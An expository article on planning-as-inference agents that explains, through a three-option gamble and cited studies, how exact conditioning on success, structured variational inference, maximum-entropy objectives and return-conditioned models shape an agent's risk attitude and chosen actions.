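# How approximate inference changes the actions of planning-as-inference agents

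## What a planning-as-inference agent computes and where errors enter

Planning as inference is a family of methods in which an agent chooses what to do by computing a probability distribution. The agent has a probabilistic model of how its actions lead to outcomes. It assumes that things will go well and works out which actions are probable given that assumption. In *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint compares this to perception. A perceiving system infers the state of the world from its observations, and a planning system uses the same mathematics to infer its actions from its goals. Robotics, reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) and theoretical neuroscience all use versions of the idea.

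Treating planning as inference is attractive largely because engineers can then use the inference algorithms that statisticians have already built. Most of these algorithms are approximate, because computing the exact distribution usually takes too much computation, and they don't all approximate it in the same way. An agent acts on the distribution it has computed, so two agents with the same goals and the same model of the world can behave differently only because they run different inference algorithms.

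### The decision problem

A *state* s describes the agent's situation, and an *action* a is something it can do there. The *dynamics* p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′. A *reward* r is a number that measures how good a step was, and a *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states and actions up to a final step T. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and reinforcement learning normally looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A *plan*, by contrast, is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) insist on this distinction in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. It matters when outcomes are random, because only a policy can respond to the state the agent actually reaches.

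*Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) describes a problem in which an agent chooses once among three options. This example is enough to show most of what follows.

| Option | Payoff | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Left | 4 or 0 with equal probability | 2 |
| Down | always 1 | 1 |

A risk-neutral agent ignores the spread of the payoffs and goes left. A sufficiently risk-seeking agent goes right for the chance of 10, and a sufficiently risk-averse one goes down for the certain 1. Each option leads to its own end states, five in all, so the reward depends only on the end state, and anyone who knows the end state also knows which option the agent took. Because the agent makes only one decision, a plan and a deterministic policy are equivalent.

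### Conditioning on success

*Control as inference* is the form of planning as inference most common in reinforcement learning. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives what has become its standard presentation. States, actions and dynamics already form a graphical model, meaning a diagram of random variables in which arrows mark which variable depends on which. Levine adds one more variable at each step, a binary "optimality" variable Oₜ, and ties its probability to the reward:

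p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) ∝ exp(λ r(sₜ, aₜ))

The reward scale λ controls how sharply reward separates good steps from bad ones. The name "optimality" is a loose one, as Granados and colleagues admit. Nobody ever observes Oₜ. The agent pretends to have observed that it equals 1 at every step, and Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution over trajectories:

p(τ | O₁:T = 1) ∝ p(τ) × exp(λ × total reward of τ)

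Here p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the model before conditioning, with actions drawn from a prior, usually uniform. A trajectory gets a high posterior probability if it is likely under p(τ) and has high reward.

A probability can't exceed 1, so exp(λr) can be used as a probability only if every reward is zero or less. Levine points out that subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward meets this condition without changing the posterior. In the three-option example, the payoffs 10, 4, 1 and 0 become 0, −6, −9 and −10.

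Consider first a version without chance, in which the three options always pay their averages of 1, 2 and 1. With λ = 1 and a uniform prior, the posterior gives left a probability of 58% and the other two 21% each. With λ = 3, left rises to 91%, and with λ = 0.1 it falls to 36%, barely above the prior's 33%. *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference* describes the two extremes in terms of the optimality variable, which is ambiguous when the scale is small and becomes deterministic as the scale grows. Notation varies between papers. Levine's α and the β of Granados and colleagues both equal 1/λ. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, uses λ for a temperature that divides the cost, so a small λ in his notation corresponds to a large λ here.

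In a problem with many steps, the agent can work backward from the end instead of listing every trajectory. Define βₜ(s, a) as the probability that all steps from t onward are optimal if the agent takes action a in state s at time t. At the last step, this is exp(λr). At each earlier step, the agent multiplies exp(λr) by the average of the next step's β over the states that might follow. If the action prior is uniform, dividing βₜ(s, a) by its sum over actions gives the posterior probability of each action. The logarithm of β corresponds to the value of an action in ordinary reinforcement learning. When the dynamics are deterministic, Levine recovers the usual backward recursion for values, with a softened maximum over actions. When the dynamics are stochastic, the recursion averages exponentiated values over the possible next states, so exact conditioning on success favors gambles.

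### Preferences as a prior

*Active inference*, which comes from neuroscience, uses no optimality variable. The agent has a *preference prior* p̂(x), a distribution over the future states x that it would like to see, and looks for plans whose predicted results resemble it. To connect this with reward, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, take the preference prior to be proportional to exponentiated reward, so that states that pay more are states the agent "expects" more. Each plan u then gets a score, its *expected free energy*, and lower is better. In the form that Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries give it:

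G(u) = E[ log q(x | u) / p̂(x) ] + E[ log 1 / q(y | x, θ) ] − E[ log q(θ | y, x) / q(θ | x) ]

q denotes the agent's beliefs, y its future observations, and θ the world parameters it doesn't yet know. The averages are over the agent's predictions under plan u.

- The first term is *risk*: the gap between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers.
- The second is *ambiguity*: how unpredictable the observations would still be if the agent knew the state and the parameters. It counts against plans that lead where the senses are unreliable.
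- The last is *novelty*: how much the agent expects its observations to teach it about θ. It enters with a minus sign, so learning lowers the score.

A T-shaped maze, one of the test environments used by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, shows why the extra terms are useful. One arm holds a reward, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which arm. The detour to the cue brings no reward by itself, but if the reward's location is one of the unknown parameters, the detour scores well on novelty. The agent then has a reason to check the cue before choosing an arm.

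In the three-option example, the agent knows the odds and can see where it has ended up, so ambiguity and novelty are both zero and only risk remains. With λ = 1 and the preference prior spread over the five end states, the expected free energy G is 7.31 for left, 8.68 for right and 9.00 for down. The agent chooses left, which has the lowest G, as a risk-neutral agent would. It also prefers right to down, though both have an expected reward of 1, because risk equals a constant minus both λ times the expected reward and the entropy of the outcome (its unpredictability). Minimizing expected free energy here is therefore close to maximizing expected reward, but it also favors outcomes that are more spread out.

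The agent turns scores into a distribution over plans, q(u) ∝ p(u) exp(−G(u) − C(u)), where p(u) is a prior over plans and C(u) is a complexity penalty for beliefs that depart from the model. If the agent takes its predictions directly from the model, C(u) is zero. If the prior is also uniform, left receives about 70% of the probability.

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) writes both frameworks in a common notation and traces their difference to how each encodes value. Control as inference keeps goals outside the agent's model of the world and adds them through the likelihood of the optimality variable, while active inference builds them into the model as a prior over what the agent will observe. The active inference objective also includes an expected information gain. Control as inference lacks this term, and its exploration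 comes only from keeping the actions random. For most questions about approximation the two are closely related, since in both the agent fits a distribution q to a target it can't compute exactly.

### Approximating the posterior

The most common way to do the fitting is *variational inference*. The designer picks a family of distributions simple enough to handle, and the algorithm searches the family for the member closest to the exact posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

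KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(τ) log( q(τ) / p(τ) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on the order in which they are compared. In the earlier example with certain payoffs, the exact posterior p at λ = 1 was 21%, 58% and 21%. If the agent settles on an approximation q that always goes left, KL(q ‖ p) is only 0.55, but KL(p ‖ q) is infinite because q gives zero probability to two options that have positive probability under p. An algorithm that minimizes KL(q ‖ p) can therefore ignore good alternatives, which is impossible when minimizing KL(p ‖ q). The Kullback–Leibler divergence belongs to the Rényi family, and the choice of divergence within that family changes the agent's attitude to risk.

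It may look as though the agent would need the exact posterior in order to measure its distance from it. It doesn't, thanks to an identity:

log p(O = 1) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ p(τ | O = 1)), where L(q) = E[λ × total reward] − KL(q ‖ p(τ))

The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, so raising L(q) lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. L(q) is the reward the agent expects under q minus a penalty for moving away from the model's own distribution, and the agent can compute or estimate both. L(q) is called the variational lower bound, and −L(q) is called the *variational free energy*. If we shift the certain payoffs in the example so that the best one is zero, log p(O = 1) is −0.55 and L(q) for "always left" is −1.10. The difference is the 0.55 from before. Granados and colleagues note that the bound is tight when q equals the exact posterior, so an agent with an unrestricted family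 and a perfect optimizer would make no approximation error.

In practice, designers restrict the family in different ways. A *mean-field* family treats variables, or groups of them, as independent. *Structured variational inference*, which Levine recommends for control, fixes the agent's beliefs about the dynamics to match the model's, so only the policy can vary.

The other main method is *message passing*, which computes a belief for each small group of variables in the graphical model and passes summaries between neighboring groups until the beliefs agree. The backward recursion for β is an example. The result is exact on models shaped like a chain or a tree. On models with loops, the same procedure, *belief propagation*, is only approximate. It seeks to minimize the *Bethe free energy*, which approximates the true free energy using only beliefs about neighboring variables, and it may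 never converge.

*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) compares inference methods on a block-stacking task, in which an agent rearranges piles of blocks around a ring by moving one block at a time. Exact inference needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for only 4 blocks on 6 locations over 11 steps. Belief propagation was fast and found a correct plan every time on rings of 4 locations. On larger rings it failed to converge, largely regardless of the number of blocks, and left the agent without a usable plan. Given the same model and goals, the cluster variation method, a related algorithm that needs more computation, found a correct plan in every instance tested.

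### From a distribution to an action

Once the agent has computed a posterior over actions, it still has to choose one. If it samples from the posterior in the version with certain payoffs, it goes left 58% of the time and takes options it rates as worse the other 42%. If it takes the most probable action, it always goes left. These two agents behave differently even though both have computed the same distribution exactly. The difference shrinks as λ grows, because the posterior concentrates on the best option. Levine shows that the solution approaches that of standard optimal control in the limit.

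Agents differ in how they choose an action from the inferred distribution. Kappen and colleagues took the most probable move at each step and broke ties at random. Ties arose in moving a tower halfway around a ring of four locations, where the first block can go either way round with equal probability. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Honda reports that controllers often reduce the distribution to its mean before acting. This is harmless when the distribution has one peak, but when it has two, such as for passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, the mean can point at the obstacle. Controllers of this kind also infer a whole sequence of actions, carry out only the first, then observe the new state and replan. The next inference may therefore correct a poor one, unless the first action has already caused damage.

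### Origins

The idea is older than its current name. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) credits early versions to Cooper and to Shachter, who replaced reward with an auxiliary random variable, so that maximizing reward became maximizing the likelihood of a desired observation. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treated actions as hidden variables with priors and computed their posterior, conditioned on reaching a goal state within a given number of steps. *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (Toussaint and Storkey, 2006) removed the need to fix the number of steps and allowed arbitrary rewards instead of a single goal.

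Control theorists arrived at planning as inference by a different route. In 2005 Kappen showed that, for a class of continuous problems, the optimal cost is an average over random paths. Todorov studied problems that penalize the agent for pushing a system away from its uncontrolled behavior, and found that the standard backward recursion for them is a form of message passing. Kappen and colleagues then wrote the entire cost of control as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which made the control problem identical to an inference problem and allowed the use of existing approximation methods. Friston's active inference, which came out of a theory of the brain, goes further than the others by replacing reward with prior beliefs about the states an agent should occupy. Friston and colleagues argue that such beliefs can specify any optimal policy.

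### Three sources of unexpected action

Suppose someone watches such an agent in the three-option problem, expects it to go left, and sees it go right. The mismatch could have three different causes.

The agent may have a *wrong world model*. If it believes that right pays 10 with probability 0.3, it calculates an expected reward of 3 for right, and going right is sensible given that belief. Better inference would not help. Much of the work on planning as inference sets this possibility aside. Toussaint and Storkey, for instance, assume that the transition and reward probabilities are given. Query mismatch and approximation error are more interesting here because they can occur even with a perfect model.

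*Query mismatch* is the difference between what the exact posterior recommends and what maximizes expected reward. Exact inference doesn't remove it, because the agent is answering a slightly different question from the one its designer intended. Toussaint and Storkey criticized Attias's method for this reason. The most probable sequence of actions, given that the agent reaches the goal, isn't necessarily the sequence with the highest expected reward. Conditioning on optimality has a related problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the dynamics in the exact posterior differ from the true dynamics and are biased toward favorable outcomes.

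The mismatch comes from this particular query, and other queries avoid it. Toussaint and Storkey make the reward itself a binary event whose probability is proportional to the payoff, with no exponential. Dividing the payoffs in the example by 10 makes the probability of that event 0.1 for right, 0.2 for left and 0.1 for down, the same ratios as the expected rewards. Starting from equal odds, the posterior gives left a probability of one half. If the agent adopts that posterior as its new policy and repeats the calculation, the probability of left rises to two thirds, then four fifths, and approaches one. They also offer a greedier update that puts all the probability on the best action, which in this example selects left after one round. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead infers a posterior over whole policies, with each policy's expected return as its log-probability up to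 a constant. For the three policies that always pick one option, this gives the same 21%, 58% and 21% as the version with certain payoffs, even though the payoffs are now random. An agent that samples from that posterior still goes right about one time in five, so a query that ranks the options correctly does not guarantee the best action every time.

*Approximation error* is the difference between the exact posterior and the distribution that the agent computes. An obvious example is belief propagation that never converges on a large ring of blocks. A less harmful example is the approximation that assigns all its probability to going left in the version where payoffs are certain. Its probabilities are badly wrong, but an agent that takes the most probable action still chooses the same action as it would under the exact posterior.

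More accurate inference does not always bring the agent closer to the behavior its designer wanted, because these sources of error do not simply add up. Structured variational inference keeps the agent's beliefs about the dynamics fixed, which generally moves its distribution away from the exact posterior whenever outcomes are partly random. Levine recommends this restriction because it removes the bias toward lucky outcomes.

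## Why exact conditioning on success favors gambles

In the three-option example with λ = 1, an agent that conditions exactly on success goes right almost every time. It earns 1.01 on average, less than the 1.33 it would earn by picking an option at random. The agent uses the correct odds and makes no inference error, so the low average comes from how conditioning on success treats chance.

### Where the expected value should stand

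The backward recursion uses two quantities. As before, βₜ(s, a) is the probability that all steps from t onward are optimal if the agent takes action a in state s. βₜ(s) is the same probability before the agent has chosen an action. With an action prior p(a | s), the ordinary rules of probability give

βₜ(s) = Σₐ p(a | s) βₜ(s, a)

βₜ(s, a) = exp(λ r(s, a)) × Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) βₜ₊₁(s′)

The second line is the backward recursion in symbols. Now take logarithms, writing Q for log βₜ(s, a) and V for log βₜ(s):

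Q(s, a) = λ r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

Ordinary reinforcement learning has E[V(s′)] where this formula has log E[exp V(s′)]. If only one next state is possible, the logarithm undoes the exponential and the two are equal. When the possible next states differ in value, log E[exp V(s′)] is larger, and a single very good outcome can dominate it. Levine warns that an agent using this recursion may take extreme risks as long as a high reward is possible.

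In the three-option example, the value V of an end state is just λ times its payoff. With λ = 1 and a uniform prior, the calculation looks like this:

| Option | Expected reward | Average of exp(reward) | Logarithm of that average | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 2,203.5 | 7.70 | 98.6% |
| Left | 2 | 27.8 | 3.33 | 1.2% |
| Down | 1 | 2.7 | 1.00 | 0.1% |

Almost all of the 2,203.5 comes from the outcome that pays 10, since exp(10) is about 22,026 and a tenth of that is about 2,202.6.

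The recursion also averages exponentials over the agent's later actions, because V(s) = log Σₐ p(a | s) exp Q(s, a). A competent agent will pick the best action in state s, so the state is worth the maximum of Q, but V(s) is never higher than that maximum. Exact conditioning is therefore too pessimistic about the agent's future choices, even though it is too optimistic about chance.

### What the agent comes to believe

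The same optimism appears in the agent's beliefs about the world. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next state, given the action and given that everything from then on is optimal:

p(s′ | s, a, O = 1) = p(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′) / Σₓ p(x | s, a) exp V(x)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible next states x. The agent multiplies each next state's true probability by the exponential of that state's value, then rescales. If it goes right in the example, it believes it will win the prize with probability 99.96%, although the probability under its own model is 10%. Under its posterior, it expects to earn about 9.91.

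Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, call this the "optimistic agent problem". They also rewrite the optimistic term in a way that explains it. Let p* be the tilted dynamics and p the true ones. Then

log E[exp V(s′)] = E*[V(s′)] − KL(p* ‖ p)

where E* is the average under p*. The agent values an action as though it could choose the dynamics as well as the action, at a price that depends on how far it moves them. For right, tilting the odds raises the expected payoff from 1 to almost 10 and costs only 2.30, which leaves the 7.70 in the table.

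Exact conditioning on success especially underweights rare disasters. Consider an option that yields a reward of 0 with 99% probability and −100 with 1% probability. Its expected reward is −1, but exact conditioning at λ = 1 values it at about −0.01, because removing an event with a probability of 1% hardly changes the distribution. The agent would therefore accept this option in exchange for a certain reward of 0.02.

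Arriojas and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small maze beside a cliff. In six of the cells, wind can push the agent left or down, each with a probability of 35%. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and falling into a trap carries a penalty of 5 and returns the agent to the start. The agent that conditions exactly underestimates how often the wind will blow it off the cliff, so its policy is suboptimal. They point out that the tilted dynamics are useful if someone can change the system, for instance by adjusting a robot's friction. The agent goes wrong when it assumes control that it doesn't have.

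### Exponential utility

Economists and control theorists call this preference *exponential utility*. An agent with exponential utility ranks gambles by the average of exp(λ × reward) instead of the average reward. Dividing the logarithm of that average by λ gives the *entropic risk measure*, which is the certain reward the agent would consider as good as the gamble. At λ = 1, the agent would turn down a certain reward of 7 to go right, even though going right gives an average reward of 1.

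Granados and colleagues show that, apart from a constant factor, the entropic risk measure is the same thing as log p(O = 1). A policy that makes success as probable as possible is therefore a policy with the highest exponential utility. Expanding the measure for small λ gives

expected reward + (λ/2) × variance + smaller terms

With a positive λ, higher variance makes an option more attractive to the agent (a negative λ makes the agent risk-averse). In the example, the variances are 9 for right, 4 for left and 0 for down. If only the first two terms counted, the agent would switch from left to right at λ = 0.4, but it actually switches near λ = 0.19. Most of the difference comes from right's small chance of a very large gain, which skews its payoff in a way the variance doesn't capture.

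A small enough λ makes the agent prefer left, but lowering λ also weakens its preference for better options in general. At λ = 0.1 the exact posterior gives left 35%, right 33% and down 31%, so an agent that samples from it chooses almost at random. No positive λ raises left above about 36%. An agent that takes the most probable action goes left at λ = 0.1, but only by a margin of two percentage points. A designer would also have to know the size of the possible prizes in advance to set λ low enough.

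The result also depends on where the designer puts the randomness. In the example, chance determines the end state, which determines the reward. A designer could instead describe the same gamble as a single step with a random reward and enter only the average reward into the model. The exponential would then apply to the averages 1, 2 and 1, and exact conditioning would favor left, with a probability of 58%. Granados and colleagues criticize earlier methods for assuming deterministic rewards and so ignoring part of the risk. This omission helps a designer who wants a risk-neutral agent, but only when the randomness is in the rewards, because the exponential still affects how the agent treats randomness in the dynamics.

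### Holding the dynamics fixed

The standard repair is structured variational inference, in which only the policy π can vary:

q(τ) = p(s₁) × Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ)

When the agent substitutes this q into the lower bound L(q), the dynamics appear in both q(τ) and p(τ) and cancel. If the action prior is uniform, what remains, up to a constant, is

E[ Σₜ λ r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

H is the entropy of the policy. The agent now maximizes ordinary expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, an objective called *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*.

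To find the best policy, the agent works backward again. At the last step, the policy that maximizes λr plus entropy is proportional to exp(λr). At each earlier step, the policy is proportional to exp Q, with

Q(s, a) = λ r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The expected value is back where it should be. In the example at λ = 1, the three values of Q are 1, 2 and 1, so the agent goes left with probability 57.6% and takes each of the other options with probability 21.2%. Raising λ no longer makes it reckless:

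| λ | Exact posterior: right / left / down | Structured inference: right / left / down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% / 35% / 31% | 32% / 36% / 32% |
| 0.5 | 73% / 19% / 8% | 27% / 45% / 27% |
| 1 | 98.6% / 1.2% / 0.1% | 21% / 58% / 21% |
| 3 | over 99.9% / under 0.1% / under 0.1% | 5% / 91% / 5% |

The repaired agent is, by design, a worse approximation to the exact posterior. A crude approximation that always goes right and assigns probability 1 to winning the prize has a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior of only 0.014 at λ = 1, which is excellent by the usual standard. The repaired agent's structured inference has a divergence of 5.16, the lowest possible for any distribution that keeps the true odds. Yet the repaired agent earns 1.58 on average, compared with 1 for the crude approximation.

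Using a more flexible q to close the gap of 5.16 between L(q) and log p(O = 1) makes the agent gamble again if the added flexibility includes beliefs about the dynamics. Granados and colleagues observe this in earlier methods that let those beliefs vary.

Arriojas and colleagues keep exact inference and change the model instead. They make the dynamics just pessimistic enough to cancel the optimism that conditioning adds, and correct the reward to match. For the action right in the example, the altered model would put the chance of the prize at about 1 in 200,000 and add 0.89 to the reward. Conditioning on success then raises the believed chance back to exactly 10%, and the value of right becomes 1. The resulting policy is the same as under structured inference. In problems with many steps, the right amount of pessimism and the values depend on each other, so their algorithm alternates between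 updating the two until the posterior dynamics match the real ones. It worked in the small environments they tried, but they have no proof that it always converges, and the agent has to use a deliberately false model.

### The price of the repair

The repaired agent still chooses at random. At λ = 1 it averages 1.58, well below the 2 it would get by always going left. Taking the most probable action solves this in the example but not in general, because the agent's objective also rewards randomness in its later choices.

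*VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample. One action gives a reward of 1. The other gives no reward but leads to a state where the agent can choose among k actions, all equally worthless. Choosing among them at random adds an entropy bonus of log k. At λ = 1 and without discounting, three worthless actions are enough to make the unrewarded first action more probable than the rewarded one. At λ = 3, it takes 21. The problem arises partly because the calculation counts k choices after one action and none after the other. If the agent instead measured its randomness relative to a uniform prior over the available actions, the bonus would disappear.

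*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a different example, which still holds after that correction. An action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, the tenth of the actions nearest to zero give a reward of 1 and all the others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. A skilled agent should go to the good state and pick a number near zero. But with λ = 1, a uniform prior and no discounting, the good state has a value V of log(0.1 × e), or about −1.30, while the bad state has a value of −1, so the agent prefers the bad state, where it doesn't need to act precisely.

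Zhang and colleagues trained two widely used algorithms on this problem (with slight discounting). Soft actor-critic, which maximizes reward plus entropy, settled in the middle of the wrong half of the range. Proximal policy optimization, their comparison without the maximum entropy objective, chose correctly. They also prove that, in any decision problem with continuous actions, adding states can turn the maximum entropy policy at a chosen state into any desired policy without changing the truly optimal one. The theorem shows only that such problems exist, but their experiments suggest that similar ones arise in practice. In a simulation of a quadrotor drone with simplified physics, soft actor-critic quickly learned to follow a path. With more realistic physics, it always failed, while proximal policy optimization succeeded.

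The agent's own choices are the only random part of the toy problem, so exact conditioning would lead to the same mistake. The repair corrects the agent's optimism about chance but not its pessimism about its own later actions.

Levine's reply is to raise λ, which shrinks the entropy bonus relative to the reward. In the toy problem, any λ above about 1.15 makes the good state more valuable. This works only with the repair, because raising λ under exact conditioning makes the gambling worse. Fellows and colleagues object that designers rarely know enough about a problem to choose λ well beforehand. Their method ties the policy's randomness to how inconsistent the agent's value estimates are, so the agent explores while learning and becomes deterministic once its estimates are right. They report results similar to soft actor-critic's on simple control tasks and substantially better on complex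 ones.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some randomness helps an agent explore and can make its policy robust to disturbances, and that soft actor-critic outperforms most alternatives on many standard benchmarks. They conclude that the entropy bonus does harm mainly in tasks where a few moments require precise actions and mistakes can't be undone.

### Models that learn to imitate lucky trajectories

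An agent can learn the same optimism from data, without an explicit optimality variable. Around 2021, *return-conditioned* sequence models became popular in reinforcement learning, the best known being the Decision Transformer. Engineers train a network on recorded trajectories to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward the trajectory went on to earn. To use it, they input a high total and carry out the action the network predicts. The network estimates which actions usually came before a high reward, which is again a posterior given success.

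Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how conditioning on success fails when outcomes are random. In their simplest test, one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average. The data contain all three equally often. One gamble has a 50% chance of paying 1 but averages −2.5. Among the trajectories that earned exactly 1, a third took that gamble, so a network that has learned the data perfectly will take it a third of the time when conditioned on a reward of 1. Its average reward will be −0.17.

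More data doesn't help, because the network already predicts correctly what it was trained to predict. Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. Training the return-conditioned model on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve it. They also proved that, even with unlimited data, a model of this kind reliably achieves the outcome it is conditioned on only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged. This condition holds in deterministic environments, and most of the benchmarks in use at the time were deterministic or nearly so, which helps explain why the models had seemed to work so well.

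Their solution, ESPER, conditions on something that luck can't affect. It sorts trajectories into groups, with a training penalty if a trajectory's group helps to predict random events, and replaces each trajectory's reward with its group's average. In the three-option example, the groups could simply be the three options, with average rewards of 1, 2 and 1, and conditioning on 2 would make the agent choose left. On the game 2048, the return-conditioned model won 57% of games at best, conservative Q-learning (a standard method that estimates values) won 70%, and ESPER won 81%. However, ESPER needs a reasonably good learned model of the dynamics, and its training can be sensitive to settings.

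Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, later explained more precisely when conditioning on success does harm. Imitating successful trajectories copies their actions but "cannot re-create the luck" that went with them. Russo proves that imitating the successes exactly still never lowers expected reward, even in a random environment, if the probability of "success" is proportional to the reward. Toussaint and Storkey used this same linear query, and in the example one round of it raises a randomly choosing agent's average reward from 1.33 to 1.50. But it can improve the agent too slowly. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of conditioning closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always taking the better option.

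Engineers often define success as a total reward above some threshold, and that guarantee no longer applies. Starting from equal numbers of each option in the example, the definition of success decides which option the agent favors:

| "Success" means earning | Right | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 0 | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| more than 3 | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| more than 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

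The middle threshold works better than the linear query, and the highest one produces an agent that only gambles. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 options. One reliably yields about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds favor the reliable option more strongly than the linear query does. Very high thresholds favor the volatile options, and the agent performs worse than when it started.

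Russo's formula predicts how a substitute definition of success changes the expected reward. It multiplies how strongly the definition separates the actions by the correlation, across actions, between the chance of success under that definition and the true expected reward. Russo treats control as inference separately, but the formula also fits the one-step example, where exp(λr), rescaled to stay below 1, is another definition of success. At λ = 1 this definition separates the three options very strongly, but the chance of success under it has a correlation of −0.49 with expected reward. The formula therefore predicts a reward 0.32 below the 1.33 of random choice, which gives the 1.01 that the exactly conditioned agent earns.

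## How the type of inference changes the plan

Exact conditioning finds the probability of an action by adding up the probabilities of all the successful trajectories that begin with it. An agent could instead look for the most probable trajectory and take its first action, or for the best sequence of actions to fix in advance. Researchers have called all of these planning as inference. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compared them in one mathematical framework and found that none of them matches planning exactly when outcomes are random. They then worked out a type of inference that does.

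### Four types of inference

R is the total reward of a trajectory, and P(x | a) is the probability of its states x given its actions a. All four types of inference start from the product P(x | a) exp(λR) and differ in how they combine it across trajectories.

- *Marginal inference* adds up the product over all states and all actions. This is exact conditioning on success, with its optimism about chance.
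- *MAP inference* (for "maximum a posteriori") finds the one trajectory with the largest product.
- *Marginal MAP inference* adds up over the states but maximizes over the actions, which gives the best sequence of actions fixed in advance.
- *Planning inference*, the type that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues propose, maximizes over policies, so a later action can depend on the state the agent has reached by then.

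Taking the logarithm of the result and dividing by λ gives a value in units of reward. In the three-option example at λ = 0.1, the values are:

| Type of inference | Value | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.00 | Down |
| Marginal, with a uniform action prior | 1.61 | Left |
| Marginal MAP | 2.20 | Left |
| Planning | 2.20 | Left |
| Marginal, with no action prior | 12.59 | Left |

Marginal inference has two rows because the sum over actions can include or omit a prior. Omitting a uniform prior raises the value by a constant, which doesn't change the agent's preferences. Marginal MAP and planning inference agree here because the agent makes only one decision, so it can't react to anything.

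The values follow the same order in every problem, except that MAP can be above or below marginal inference with a uniform prior. MAP can't exceed marginal MAP, because the largest of several positive terms can't exceed their sum. Marginal inference with a uniform prior can't either, because an average over action sequences can't exceed the best of them. Planning inference is at least as high as marginal MAP, because a fixed action sequence is a special case of a policy. Marginal inference without a prior is the highest.

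If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent knows its starting state, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all give the same value, because each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sequence of states and there are no alternative outcomes to sum over or react to. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use this to explain why MAP and marginal MAP have often worked well as planning methods. Marginal inference can still give the wrong value, but it leads to correct choices if the task is only to reach a goal, because only actions that can reach the goal have a positive probability.

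Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues expect a type of inference to choose better actions the closer its value is to that of planning inference, which would make marginal MAP the best of the three older types. This is only a tendency, because an error that raises every option equally doesn't change which one is chosen. In the table, MAP is 1.20 away from planning inference and chooses a different option, while marginal inference without a prior is more than 10 away and chooses the same one.

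### The same energy with different entropy terms

Each type can also be written as a variational problem, in which the agent looks for the beliefs q about states and actions that maximize

F(q) = (1/λ) × ( E[log P(x | a) + λR] + H )

The expectation is an average over q, and its negative is called the *energy*. It is the same for all four types. Only the entropy term H differs. If the agent knows its starting state, H is a sum over steps of the following terms:

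| Type of inference | Entropy term at each step |
|---|---|
| Marginal | randomness of the next state, plus randomness of the action in the current state |
| Planning | randomness of the next state |
| Marginal MAP | randomness of the next state, minus the mutual information between state and action |
| MAP | zero |

Here the randomness of the next state is its entropy given the current state and action. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. In marginal MAP, it penalizes beliefs in which the action depends on the state. The best beliefs incur no penalty because they put all their probability on one sequence of actions.

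The entropy of the next state is what ranks left above down. At λ = 0.1 and before dividing by λ, the best beliefs about left score −0.45 on the expectation and 0.67 on the entropy, for a total of 0.22. Down has only one outcome, so its entropy is zero, and its total is 0.10. A MAP agent's score leaves out the entropy, so the best it can get for left is −0.29, by assuming it will win the 4, and it ranks left below down.

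With planning inference at λ = 1, the agent still gambles by going right, because it maximizes the same exponential utility as before. But a designer can lower λ without making the agent act at random, because the entropy term contains no bonus for random actions. At λ = 0.01, the agent goes left every time.

As λ approaches zero, planning inference becomes ordinary maximization of expected reward. To see why, rewrite its objective as

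F(q) = E[R] − (1/λ) × (divergence of the agent's beliefs about the dynamics from the model)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is added up over the steps. A small λ makes it very expensive to believe in good luck, and in the limit the agent has to use the true odds. For a problem with a manageable number of states, the limit is a standard linear program for finding the best policy.

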